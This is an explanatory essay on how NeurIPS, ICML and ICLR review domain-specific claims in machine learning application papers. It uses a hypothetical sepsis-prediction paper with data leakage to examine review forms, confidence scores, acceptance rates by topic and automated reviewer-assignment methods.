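# Can machine learning venues adequately review domain-specific claims in application papers?

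## What has to be checked in an application paper?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field publish much of their work at large annual conferences, which play the role that journals play in most other sciences. Fellow researchers review each manuscript, and acceptance counts as publication. Three of the most prominent conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

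Many papers at machine learning conferences are application papers, which use machine learning on a problem from medicine, law, chemistry or another discipline. These papers make domain claims, statements that require knowledge of that discipline, rather than of machine learning, to check. Examples are "low blood pressure is a late sign of this disease" and "these two clauses have the same legal effect". Most reviewers come from machine learning, so they can accept a paper whose domain claims are wrong, or reject a sound paper because they do not understand the reasons for its methods.

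### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, the website all three conferences use for reviewing. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers partly based on these bids. Each paper also gets an area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees its reviews and recommends whether to accept it.

The review process is quick. In 2026, ICML closed submissions on 28 January and announced decisions on 30 April, 92 days later. Reviewers had from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews, and ICML aimed to assign each of them five or six papers. It told area chairs to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and to ensure that it received at least three high-quality reviews. Authors responded to the reviews between 24 March and 7 April, and reviewers and area chairs continued their private discussion until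 12 April. Area chairs had until 13 April to submit their meta-reviews, short texts that give a recommendation and the main reasons for or against the paper.

NeurIPS spreads similar steps over about twenty weeks. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set the paper deadline at 6 May and notification at 24 September, but reviewers again had only four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, according to the NeurIPS reviewer timetable. In 2026 the conference also began a pilot in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors respond, so that authors know which objections matter most. The organisers announced the pilot in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), where they told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". These details change from year to year, and Huang, Mairal and colleagues have already announced ICML's next rules in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

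NeurIPS forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders, so a reviewer who is unsure about a medical point cannot show the paper to a physician unless the physician is formally invited through OpenReview. ICML also lets area chairs bring in an external reviewer, with the help of the senior area chair who supervises them. In either case, someone has to realise within a few weeks that the paper needs an outside expert.

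They have to realise it in a very large pile. The official counts come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), from the fact sheet of ICML (2026) and from the retrospective of ICLR (2026):

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2026, main track | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
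| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

The ICLR acceptance rate understates a reviewed paper's chances because it counts the 5,042 submissions that authors withdrew and several hundred more that the organisers removed for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, 39% were accepted. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

### Three kinds of claim

In a hypothetical paper, researchers train a model on hospital records to predict sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Twelve hours after admission, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders, including antibiotics, to score the risk that a sepsis diagnosis will be recorded within the next day. The researchers propose using the model to alert staff to patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet.

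Some of the paper's claims concern the method. The paper presents a neural network that handles measurements taken at irregular intervals, and attributes the network's advantage over older ones to this design. Any specialist in such networks can judge these claims.

Other claims are about measured performance. The authors report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 on 10,000 patients whose records were not in the training data. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who goes on to get the diagnosis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

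The domain claims are harder to spot because authors leave many of them unstated. When they choose the diagnosis entry as the prediction target, they assert that it marks sepsis and that its timing is about right. When they call the model an early warning, they assert that it detects sepsis before clinicians do. They may add that earlier alerts would save lives. A reviewer can confirm the 0.89 without testing any of these claims, because the figure describes a file of records rather than patients on a ward.

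### What the physician sees

A careful machine learning reviewer checks whether any patient appears in both the training and test data, whether the model was tuned on the test set, and whether the comparison with older networks was fair. The reviewer may also compare the timestamps and find that every input dates from before the twelve-hour mark and every diagnosis from after it. The inputs therefore contain no information from the future, and the paper passes.

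An intensive-care physician checking the inputs to a sepsis prediction model would question the antibiotic orders. Clinicians who suspect sepsis start antibiotics quickly, often before laboratory confirmation, and may enter the diagnosis only hours later. An order at hour ten and a diagnosis at hour fifteen can therefore record the same judgement by the same doctor, in which case the model has learned to repeat that judgement.

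Some arithmetic, again with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test patients get the diagnosis, and that physicians had already ordered antibiotics for 400 of them when the model produced its score. Suppose that 950 of the other 9,500 patients also had an order, for minor infections or before an operation. Now draw one patient from each group. With probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, only the patient with sepsis has an order, and a model that puts patients with orders at the top ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, both patients have an order or neither does, and the model has to fall back on vital signs and laboratory results. If it ranks 65% of those pairs correctly, the AUROC comes to 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.65, or about 0.89. (In the last 2% of pairs only the patient without sepsis has an order, and the model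 gets them wrong.)

The paper reports that figure, but the tool is meant for patients whose treatment has not started, and its AUROC among them is 0.65. A program that used only antibiotic orders, and no vital signs, would have an AUROC of 0.85 on the full test set.

This fault is called data leakage. The training or test data contain information that the model would not have in real use, which inflates its measured performance. The antibiotic order does exist at hour twelve, but not for a patient whose sepsis has gone unnoticed, and the warning is useful only for such a patient. If the model were meant for planning beds, the order might be a good input. Whether something leaks therefore depends on what the prediction is for and on how the people who fill in the records behave, and timestamps are not enough to determine either.

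The antibiotic problem is fairly easy to catch. Plenty of machine learning researchers work with hospital data and would notice it, and a layperson might too. It is less obvious that deleting the antibiotic column wouldn't be enough. The physician would then ask about blood cultures and lactate measurements, which clinicians also tend to order when they suspect sepsis, so the presence of a result reveals their suspicion whatever its value. A better test would leave out every patient whom staff already suspected of having sepsis.

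Suppose a second team does that and reports an AUROC of 0.70. Its model beats the first one, which scores 0.65 on equal terms. But a reviewer who does not know why the team excluded so many patients sees 0.70 against a published 0.89, along with a smaller and oddly selected test set, and recommends rejection. Accepting a paper with leakage therefore makes reviewers more likely to reject sound papers, because its inflated score becomes the number that later papers have to beat.

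### Five types of domain error

Leakage that only someone who knows how the data arise can see also occurs outside medicine. A chemist might notice that the laboratory calculated one of the input columns from the property the model predicts.

An error in the label or target comes earlier and affects every later step. Suppose the sepsis paper had used billing codes instead of diagnosis entries. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, usually after the patient has left, so a model that predicts them well has learned something about billing as well as about disease. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Construct validity also has to be checked when a set of multiple-choice questions is offered as a measure of legal skill.

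Authors can also get the label right but choose an unsuitable metric or comparator. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of sepsis cases and stays silent for 90% of the other patients. On the 10,000 patients above, it would sound correctly 400 times and falsely 950 times. Any reviewer can do that sum, but it takes someone who has worked on a ward to judge whether nurses would keep responding to an alarm that is wrong seven times in ten. The same person would know whether to compare the alarm with last year's neural network or with the scoring sheet that staff already use.

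The most straightforward errors are false background facts. If a paper states that sepsis always causes a fever and therefore excludes every patient with a normal temperature, it leaves out real cases, some of them in frail and elderly people. A similar error in law would be a dataset that treats an overruled decision as good law. Background claims often appear in the introduction, where a reviewer from another field has little reason to doubt them.

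Reviewers also have to check whether the evidence supports a paper's conclusions about practice. The sepsis paper tested its model on old records, which cannot show whether clinicians would act on an alert, whether acting sooner would help the patients the model finds, or how the extra antibiotics would affect everyone else. Machine learning reviewers do catch overstatement, and any of them should be suspicious of "our model will save lives". Milder claims, such as "ready for use as a triage aid", are harder to judge because someone has to know what kind of study would justify them, and that differs from field to field.

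These domain errors differ from the general errors that a careful machine learning reviewer should find unaided, such as the same patient appearing in training and test data, tuning on the test set, a badly tuned baseline, or a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As a rough test, an error is general if a reviewer with the manuscript, the code, the data and unlimited time, but no knowledge of medicine, could find it. Some errors are hard to classify this way. Repeated records from one patient are a general problem once the reviewer knows they are there, but it may take someone who works at the hospital to know that. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because more time and care from the same reviewers would reduce general errors, while finding a domain error may require a reviewer who knows the field.

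### When review is adequate

Review of an application paper is adequate if each important domain claim reaches someone who can judge it, that person finds serious errors more often than not, and those findings affect the decision. A claim is important if the paper's main conclusion depends on it, and an error is serious if it invalidates that conclusion. This standard allows for some missed errors because no form of peer review catches everything.

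Whether a qualified reviewer sees the claim depends on how papers are assigned and on whether reviewers recognize the limits of their expertise. NeurIPS asks reviewers who feel unqualified to review a paper to tell the area chair right away. That safeguard works when a paper is full of unfamiliar notation. But the sepsis paper has a neural network, a test set and an AUROC, so a machine learning reviewer would find it familiar and may not realize they are unqualified to judge its medical claim.

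Even a capable reviewer may miss the error. A physician who has four weeks to review this paper and several others while running a clinic may never read the appendix that lists the inputs, and NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material.

The area chair largely determines whether the finding affects the decision. ICML expects area chairs to have broad knowledge of several areas of machine learning. Suppose three reviews are favourable and the physician's review objects to the antibiotic orders. ICML tells area chairs to go by the content of reviews rather than average scores, which helps the physician's case. It also tells them that a recommendation against the reviewers' consensus needs especially solid reasoning, so an area chair who sided with the physician would have to supply that reasoning on a medical question. The authors could rerun the model without the orders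 and report the result in their response. At NeurIPS they could not revise the manuscript at that stage, and the original submission would remain the basis for the recommendation.

All three conditions must hold together, so moderate weakness in each produces a poor result. If half of all serious domain errors reach a capable reader, that reader finds half of those, and area chairs act on four findings in five, review stops 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the errors. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 40% as long as half of the errors never reach a capable reader. Sound papers depend on the same sequence. Somebody has to see why the second sepsis team left out so many patients, recognise that the exclusion was right, and persuade an area chair who is comparing 0.70 with 0.89.

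## What do machine learning conferences ask reviewers to judge?

Researchers have long complained that, in application papers, machine learning reviewers let authors ignore the field their data come from. They have also made the opposite complaint, that reviewers turn away authors who take that field seriously.

### Complaints from inside the field

Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, brought the first complaint to ICML itself. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the previous year's conference. Of the 148 that contained experiments, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. More than a third used the UCI archive, a public collection of standard datasets that includes data on irises and mushrooms. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, but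 not for someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

Wagstaff gave two reasons for the neglect. Hardly any machine learning researchers are experts in the sciences their datasets come from, and the field does not require them to interpret their results. Reviewers did not ask which cases a model got wrong, or why the authors had picked a particular dataset. Wagstaff also criticised the AUROC, the measure in the sepsis example, because it summarises performance across all alarm thresholds, including those that nobody would use because they produce too many false alarms.

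Wagstaff suggested that domain experts not involved in the research write short "Comment" papers to accompany new machine learning results. These would inform readers but come too late to stop a paper's acceptance. Wagstaff's survey is old, and because it counted missing interpretations rather than errors, it does not show how many domain claims were wrong.

The opposite complaint comes from eleven researchers who work on applications such as climate, health and chemistry. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, describe four criticisms that reviewers often make of application papers without good reason:

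- The benchmarks are unfamiliar. Reviewers ask for results on standard datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when the method is for satellite images, whose sensors record much more than red, green and blue.
- The work is too narrow. Some reviewers dismiss all of agriculture, ecology or healthcare as a niche.
- The method is too simple. Reviewers distrust a plain method that beats elaborate ones, although people who have to run it may want it plain. In many satellite-imaging problems, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, does better than highly regarded neural networks.
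- The method is not new. Authors may have combined known parts to suit an unusual problem, and reviewers sometimes reason that somebody would have done it already if it worked so well.

Rolnick and colleagues accept that some application papers belong elsewhere, such as those that apply an existing technique to a narrow problem, so "too narrow" can be a fair objection. They write from experience and do not count how often reviewers make these criticisms or how often the criticisms are wrong.

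Their advice to reviewers follows the usual criteria. Originality can lie in a new task or a new combination of old methods. An unfamiliar dataset is acceptable if its makers have documented and tested it well. Authors should compare their method with both classical and recent approaches, and explain the field of application and its jargon to a machine learning audience. The paper must matter to machine learning in some way, but reviewers can also give weight to its importance for another field.

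Rolnick and colleagues would also like some of the reviewers of each application paper to be machine learning researchers with experience in the field concerned. Someone who has worked with hospital records for years might well catch the antibiotic orders in the sepsis paper, but that person is still not a physician, and Rolnick and colleagues do not ask for physicians as reviewers. In the same paper, they do suggest consulting researchers from the field of application when a hiring committee has to assess a candidate's claims.

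### The Use-Inspired type at NeurIPS

Rolnick and colleagues think the problem is less the conferences' guidelines than how reviewers interpret them. Two years later, Rolnick was a program chair of NeurIPS, according to the NeurIPS blog page headed *MLRC 2026* (2026), and the conference introduced guidance on interpretation that closely resembles the earlier advice.

NeurIPS (2026) asked authors in the main track to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. A Use-Inspired paper mainly contributes a way of framing or solving a problem to meet the needs of a specific real-world application. One of the organisers' examples is a paper on estimating forest canopy height. Its core models were not new, but it analysed what was special about the data and changed the training objective accordingly. Another is a paper on a climate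 model emulator, which was tested on a single well-chosen dataset against models from both machine learning and physics. Reviewers with the habits Rolnick and colleagues describe might have called the first paper unoriginal and asked for more benchmarks in the second.

In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers of Use-Inspired papers to consider whether the use case is real and meaningful. The use case should come from needs that people outside the NeurIPS community already have, not serve as an excuse for an interesting technical problem. Reviewers should also consider whether the task, methods and metrics fit the use case. They should expect non-standard datasets and look for comparisons with any non-machine-learning approaches in common use. Authors who apply existing methods should analyse why their choices work or fail.

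These instructions would help the second sepsis team, which excluded patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. The team could argue that the exclusion fits the test to the use case, and reviewers would have an official reason to value it. Reviewers would also have a reason to ask for a comparison with the scoring sheet that nurses already use.

The first team would probably do well too. Hospitals want earlier warnings of sepsis, the records are real, and the network suits measurements that arrive at irregular intervals. A physician judging whether the design fits the use case might look first at the antibiotic orders, but a reviewer without clinical knowledge could simply answer yes. The guidance therefore does more to prevent wrongful rejection than wrongful acceptance. It also may not apply, because the authors choose the type, and neither they nor the reviewers can change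 it after submission. If the first team had chosen General, its reviewers would have used the general criteria.

NeurIPS also tells reviewers to judge clarity from the point of view of a machine learning audience. Authors should explain any relevant jargon and should not assume expertise in the field of application. This is reasonable for a machine learning conference, and it makes wrongful rejection less likely because reviewers can follow the authors' reasons. But reviewers can understand an explanation without being able to check it. If authors write that a diagnosis entry marks the onset of sepsis, every reviewer will understand the sentence, but perhaps none will know that doctors often make the entry hours later. NeurIPS also limits the main text to nine pages, so explaining how clinicians fill in records leaves less room to describe the network.

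### What the review forms leave out

NeurIPS uses the same review form for all five types. Reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The ICML (2026) form is nearly identical, with "soundness" and "presentation" in place of quality and clarity. It has no equivalent of the Use-Inspired type, but in its instructions ICML tells reviewers that originality may come from applying methods to a real-world use case, and invites them to consider whether modest or domain-specific improvements could be useful in practice.

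Reviewers would normally raise a false domain claim under quality or soundness, where both conferences ask whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether the methods are appropriate. A reviewer who knows that billing codes are a poor label for sepsis can and should object there. However, neither form has a separate question about whether the paper's statements about the field of application are correct, or whether the reviewer knows that field.

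The instructions at both conferences also give theoretical analysis and experimental results as examples of support for claims. Neither kind of support would settle whether a diagnosis entry marks the onset of sepsis, which takes clinical literature or clinical experience. ICML advises reviewers to verify proofs and to check that the experiments test the hypotheses and that the empirical claims follow from the results. A reviewer could do all of this conscientiously for the first sepsis paper and still miss the leakage.

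ICML reviewers state their research expertise before they bid on papers, but the review form has no place to state whether they know the paper's field. It does ask what expertise an ethics reviewer should have if someone flags the paper for ethical problems. If an extra question asked whether a claim is correct and offered the answer "I cannot judge this", an area chair could see that all four reviewers had left the same claim unchecked, perhaps in time to find somebody who could check it. The question would not give anyone medical knowledge, and some reviewers would tick "correct" without knowing.

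The overall score creates a different problem for sound application papers. At ICML, a score of 5, "accept", is for technically solid papers that matter a great deal to one sub-area of AI or somewhat less to several areas. NeurIPS uses almost the same wording. Its guidelines let reviewers credit a Use-Inspired paper with significance for medicine, but its overall scale mentions only areas of AI. A sympathetic reviewer will treat medical machine learning as one of those areas, while a less sympathetic one has a reason to mark the paper down. A good area chair might correct an unfairly low score, since NeurIPS tells area chairs to consider whether reviewers are adapting their judgement fairly to the contribution type.

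### What a confidence score means

The confidence score is the closest thing on either form to a statement of the reviewer's knowledge. NeurIPS and ICML use the same five levels, which combine several things in one number:

| Score | Certainty | Understanding of the paper and related work | Mathematics and other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain | Very familiar with related work | Reviewer checked them carefully |
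| 4 | Confident, but not absolutely certain | Gaps are unlikely | No statement |
| 3 | Fairly confident | Gaps are possible | Reviewer did not check them carefully |
| 2 | Willing to defend the assessment | Reviewer quite likely missed central parts or does not know some related work | Reviewer did not check them carefully |
| 1 | An educated guess | Paper is outside the reviewer's area or hard to understand | Reviewer did not check them carefully |

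Suppose a specialist in neural networks for irregular data reviews the sepsis paper. This reviewer knows the earlier networks, has checked every equation and can honestly answer 5. A physician who is certain that the antibiotic orders spoil the result, but cannot follow the network that is a central part of the paper, may honestly answer 2. The physician is the better judge of the question that decides whether the tool works. The scale cannot show this because it does not separate knowledge of the method from knowledge of the application field.

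NeurIPS warns area chairs not to rely on reviewers' confidence scores and tells them to judge the quality of each review instead, because confidence "may be more a measure of personality". A physician's objection can therefore count even if the physician reports a confidence of 2. But an area chair who follows this advice may also disregard low confidence scores from all four reviewers, which can be a sign that the paper needs another reviewer.

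Research on confidence scores gives little reason to treat them as a measure of expertise. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal examined 4,332 reviews of 1,419 papers submitted to ICLR 2019. More confident reviewers gave scores slightly further from the middle of the scale, but the correlation was only 0.15, so confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in how extreme the scores were. The study had no independent measure of whether a review was right, so it can't show whether confident reviewers were better informed or just more willing to give extreme scores.

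Sun and Kejriwal also looked at 775 papers whose scores all lay between 4 and 7. Reviewers disagreed more about the rejected papers than the accepted ones (the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.80 versus 0.59). Reviewers would disagree about a sound application paper that only one of them understood, but also about a flawed paper if only one of them found the flaw.

### Acceptance rates by topic at ICLR

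If reviewers often misunderstand application papers, acceptance rates might partly reflect this. ICLR is the best place to look because it publishes unusually complete scores and decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted to the conference from 2021 to 2026. The study used software to assign each paper one or more topics based on its title and abstract, then compared acceptance rates for the 146 topics with enough papers.

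The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%. It ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. With so many topics, some will differ from the average by chance, but 19 still differed significantly after the strictest statistical correction. Among these, medical imaging had a low rate and robot manipulation had a high one, so ICLR does not seem to penalise practical subjects in general.

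Xu and colleagues then compared papers with the same average reviewer score. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful. Those are the extremes, and the median gap between two topics at that score in 2026 was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could explain a good part of a gap that size, because the observed acceptance rate for a topic with 50 papers and a true rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. When the researchers tested all 146 topics together and counted each paper once, topic improved predictions of acceptance beyond score and year (p = 0.028), which is evidence of a real difference, though not overwhelming.

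Xu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that some topics have more expert reviewers, who set a higher bar. They estimated the score at which a paper in each topic had an even chance of acceptance and compared it with the reviewers' average confidence. If confidence reflects expertise and expertise makes reviewers strict, the two should rise together, but they did not (correlation −0.102, p = 0.626). The test is weak, however. Those two figures together imply only about 25 data points, although the paper describes the test as covering 278 topics, and a test with 25 points could easily miss a moderate link. Confidence is also a poor measure of expertise, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and an even poorer measure of medical knowledge.

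The audit's main limitation is that it does not measure the quality of the papers. Medical imaging may have a low acceptance rate because reviewers fail to understand good work, because the submissions are weaker, or because its reviewers know the common errors and catch them. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, and they do not show whether the medical claims in the accepted papers were correct. Answering these questions would require domain reviewers to reassess a sample of accepted and rejected papers without knowing the decisions.

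People outside NeurIPS can't repeat the audit there with the public data. Xu and colleagues tried with the 2024 conference and found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones, because researchers rarely choose to publish the reviews of their rejected papers. NeurIPS has the complete records and could compare Use-Inspired papers with the rest. As of 23 November 2026, however, the latest posts on the NeurIPS blog included neither acceptance rates by contribution type nor any discussion of how the new guidance had worked.

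The organisers of the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language-processing research, matched reviewers to types of contribution. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier disadvantage for less mainstream types then disappeared, and that the remaining difference favoured less mainstream areas. This precedent is encouraging, but those organisers changed who reviewed the papers, whereas the NeurIPS guidance on contribution types concerns how reviewers should read the criteria.

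## Does reviewer assignment find people who know the field of application?

A conference with more than 20,000 submissions cannot choose reviewers by hand. Software assigns most of them by comparing each submission with the reviewers' earlier papers. It can find a physician for the sepsis paper only if one has joined the reviewer pool and ranks above thousands of machine learning researchers in that comparison.

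### From profile to assignment

Every reviewer has an OpenReview profile that lists past papers, employers and close colleagues. A program compares those papers with each submission and computes a similarity score. Older programs count shared words and give more weight to words that are rare in the collection, a technique called TF-IDF. Newer ones use a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close two embeddings are. Many programs use only titles and abstracts.

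The organisers then adjust the scores for the reviewers' bids. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula used for another very large conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its organisers put the text score on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised it to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A text score of 0.5 therefore became 0.84 for an eager reviewer, stayed at 0.5 for one who had not bid, and fell almost to zero for an unwilling one.

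Next, the organisers rule out conflicts of interest. At NeurIPS, reviewers may not judge papers by relatives, their doctoral advisers or students, anyone they have co-written a research article with in the past three years, or anyone they have recently shared an institution with.

The last step is an optimisation. In its usual form, the program has to

maximise Σₚ Σᵣ S(p, r) · x(p, r)

subject to four conditions:

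- Σᵣ x(p, r) = k for every paper p
- Σₚ x(p, r) ≤ u for every reviewer r
- x(p, r) = 0 if reviewer r has a conflict of interest with paper p
- x(p, r) is either 0 or 1

Here S(p, r) is the similarity score of paper p and reviewer r after bids, and x(p, r) is 1 if the program assigns r to p and 0 if it does not. Each paper gets k reviewers, and no reviewer gets more than u papers. The program looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity across the whole conference, so a paper may lose its best match if assigning that reviewer to another paper gives a higher total.

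The formula adds up the scores of a paper's reviewers, so a second reviewer who knows exactly what the first one knows counts as much as one who knows something different.

### The sepsis paper again

Suppose a small conference has two submissions, the sepsis paper with the antibiotic orders and a paper on speech recognition. Each needs two reviewers, and each reviewer can take up to two papers. Nobody has bid yet, and the similarity scores (all invented) are as follows:

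| Reviewer | Sepsis paper | Speech paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-model researcher A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Sequence-model researcher B | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Speech researcher | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Physician | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Researchers A and B have written about neural networks for irregular measurements, and most of the sepsis paper's abstract is about such a network. The physician's papers have only medical words in common with the abstract. The program assigns the sepsis paper to A and B, the speech paper to the speech researcher and A, and no paper to the physician. The total is 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 3.10.

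Now add a condition that at least one of the sepsis paper's reviewers must come from a set D of domain reviewers:

Σ x(sepsis, r) ≥ 1, summed over the reviewers r in D

The physician is the only member of D, so the program keeps A on the sepsis paper and replaces B with the physician. The speech paper keeps its reviewers, and the total falls to 2.80. The assignment is about 10% worse by the program's measure, although the sepsis paper now has a reviewer who would question the antibiotic orders. The condition is easy to write, but the organisers would still have to know which papers need it and who belongs in D.

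Without such a rule, the outcome depends on circumstances that have little to do with medicine. If each reviewer could take only one paper, the program would have to use all four people, and the assignment with the highest total score (2.75) would put the physician and B on the sepsis paper. Bids also affect the assignment. Under AAAI's formula, an "eager" bid would raise the physician's score from 0.45 to 0.82, above both researchers' scores. If A and B then bid "willing", their scores would rise to 0.91 and 0.89, and the physician would again be left off the paper.

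Bids strongly influenced paper assignments at AAAI's 2026 conference. Cui and colleagues report that, of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, at least half received only papers they had bid on. A physician who wants to review clinical papers can therefore improve the odds considerably by bidding, but first has to find those papers among thousands of others.

### How often similarity scores are wrong

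*A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) tests how well similarity scores predict expertise. The team asked 58 researchers to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year and rate, from 1 to 5, how qualified they were to review each one, which produced 477 ratings of 463 papers. The team then ran five similarity programs on the same papers, using each participant's most recent publications as a profile, and checked whether the programs could identify which of two papers a participant was better qualified to review.

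The programs chose the wrong paper in 12% to 30% of easy pairs, where the participant had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In hard pairs, where the participant had given the two papers different ratings of at least 4, the programs were wrong 36% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A word-counting program that used the papers' full text had the lowest error rate on hard pairs. The advantage over titles and abstracts was small enough to be chance, but full text could matter more for application papers. The sepsis paper's abstract might mention only "electronic health records", while the list of inputs, including the antibiotic orders, is in the appendix.

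These error rates do not measure how often assignment software finds domain experts. Of the 463 papers, 459 (99%) were in computer science, and all the participants had published in computer science. The test shows whether a program can detect that someone knows more about computer vision than about databases. It included no physicians, and no papers in which a physician and a machine learning researcher would check different things.

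A version with clinical papers would still have a weakness, because the participants rated their own expertise. As with confidence scores, researcher A could sincerely give the sepsis paper a 5, and a program that ranked A first would then count as correct.

Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants for papers that might fool the software. Their example was a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which a program might match to a specialist in information theory, a branch of mathematics. Application papers contain many words that mean different things in different fields. Rolnick and colleagues give the example of "forests", which can be woodland or random forests. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, contains a similar warning about keyword matching in interdisciplinary areas.

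### Newer methods and their tests

Better matching methods appeared in 2026, but their developers tested most of them on computer science papers. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract keywords from each reviewer's publications of the past two years. It keeps repeated keywords, so subjects a reviewer writes about often count for more. To test it, the team emailed researchers and collected 1,055 self-ratings on recent papers from five areas of computer science: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, information retrieval and machine learning.

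On these ratings and the older ones from Stelmakh and colleagues, RATE put 77.4% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.5% for word counting. Two large language models asked to score each match directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, got about 60% right. RATE's developers caution that it may be less reliable for people who have published little. That group could easily include a physician who spends most of the week on a ward and has written one paper in two years.

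*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list three to six kinds of expertise needed to review a paper and mark one or two as core. The team used these lists to train a second model to judge whether a reviewer's publications show the right expertise, then used its judgements to train a faster program that can rank reviewers for a whole conference. The faster program ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.9% for RATE and 70.0% for word counting on the same test. The slower model correctly judged whether a reviewer was suitable in 71.6% of cases.

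A list of required expertise could help application papers a lot, since it might include "how clinicians diagnose and record sepsis". But MERIT's suitability rule works against specialists from other fields, because a reviewer must cover at least one core item and at least one other item. If the only core item for the sepsis paper is neural networks for irregular data, the physician fails however much they know about sepsis. The physician would pass if the list had a core item on diagnosing sepsis and another item on hospital records. Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on computer science venues and say the approach may not carry over to fields with different reviewing norms.

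Some of this trouble comes from reducing several kinds of knowledge to one number. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (Pan, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes each reviewer separately by topics, methods and applications. Its program could record that researcher A matches the sepsis paper on method and the physician matches it on application. But it then combines the three ratings in a weighted sum, so the physician could still rank below someone who matches better on topic and method. The tests used old data from computing conferences, including 34 papers from NeurIPS 2006. *AI4Research* (2025), another survey, lists two projects that assemble multidisciplinary teams of reviewers for interdisciplinary submissions, which is closer to what the sepsis paper needs.

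One of the 2026 studies used data from outside computer science. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of finding reviewers on 435 requests for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Each team had to name one member as a reviewer, which gave a pool of 379 astronomers. The researchers treated that member as an expert on the team's own proposal and checked whether each method ranked them among the top 25 reviewers for it.

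Word counting did so for 79.5% of proposals, keywords that the astronomers had chosen themselves for 70.3%, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, for 51.5%. The gaps were much smaller when the researchers compared the rankings with the astronomers' own ratings of their expertise. Amado Olivo and colleagues think the language model blurs the fine differences in vocabulary between subfields. A newer model might do better.

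The telescope study's result is mildly encouraging for finding domain reviewers. "Lactate" and "blood culture" are rare words at a machine learning conference, so a word-counting program would give them a lot of weight if they appeared in both the submission and the physician's profile. But everyone in the study was an astronomer, and telling a galaxy specialist from an exoplanet specialist is a different task from determining that a paper about neural networks needs a physician to review it.

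### What AAAI changed in 2026

AAAI's 2026 conference shows how much organisers can change an assignment without losing much similarity between reviewers and papers. AAAI's organisers matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers and worried about collusion, in which authors arrange to review each other's work. Their new algorithm gives each possible pairing a probability and draws the assignment partly at random, which makes it harder to manipulate. It also favours reviewers from different parts of the world, and avoids assigning past co-authors to the same paper or letting two people who bid on each other's papers review them.

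In the first phase of reviewing, the new algorithm kept 97.2% of the highest possible total similarity. It cut co-author pairs from 1,028 to 158 and reciprocal pairs from 950 to zero. AAAI later credited it with getting the right papers to the right reviewers, but the published results do not test that, because they measure quality by the similarity scores themselves.

A rule for domain reviewers might reduce total similarity by no more than the 2.8% that AAAI gave up to prevent collusion and mix regions. In the example above, the sepsis paper's total similarity fell from 1.55 to 1.25, or 19%. If one paper in ten lost that much and the rest lost nothing, the conference would lose about 2% of its total similarity.

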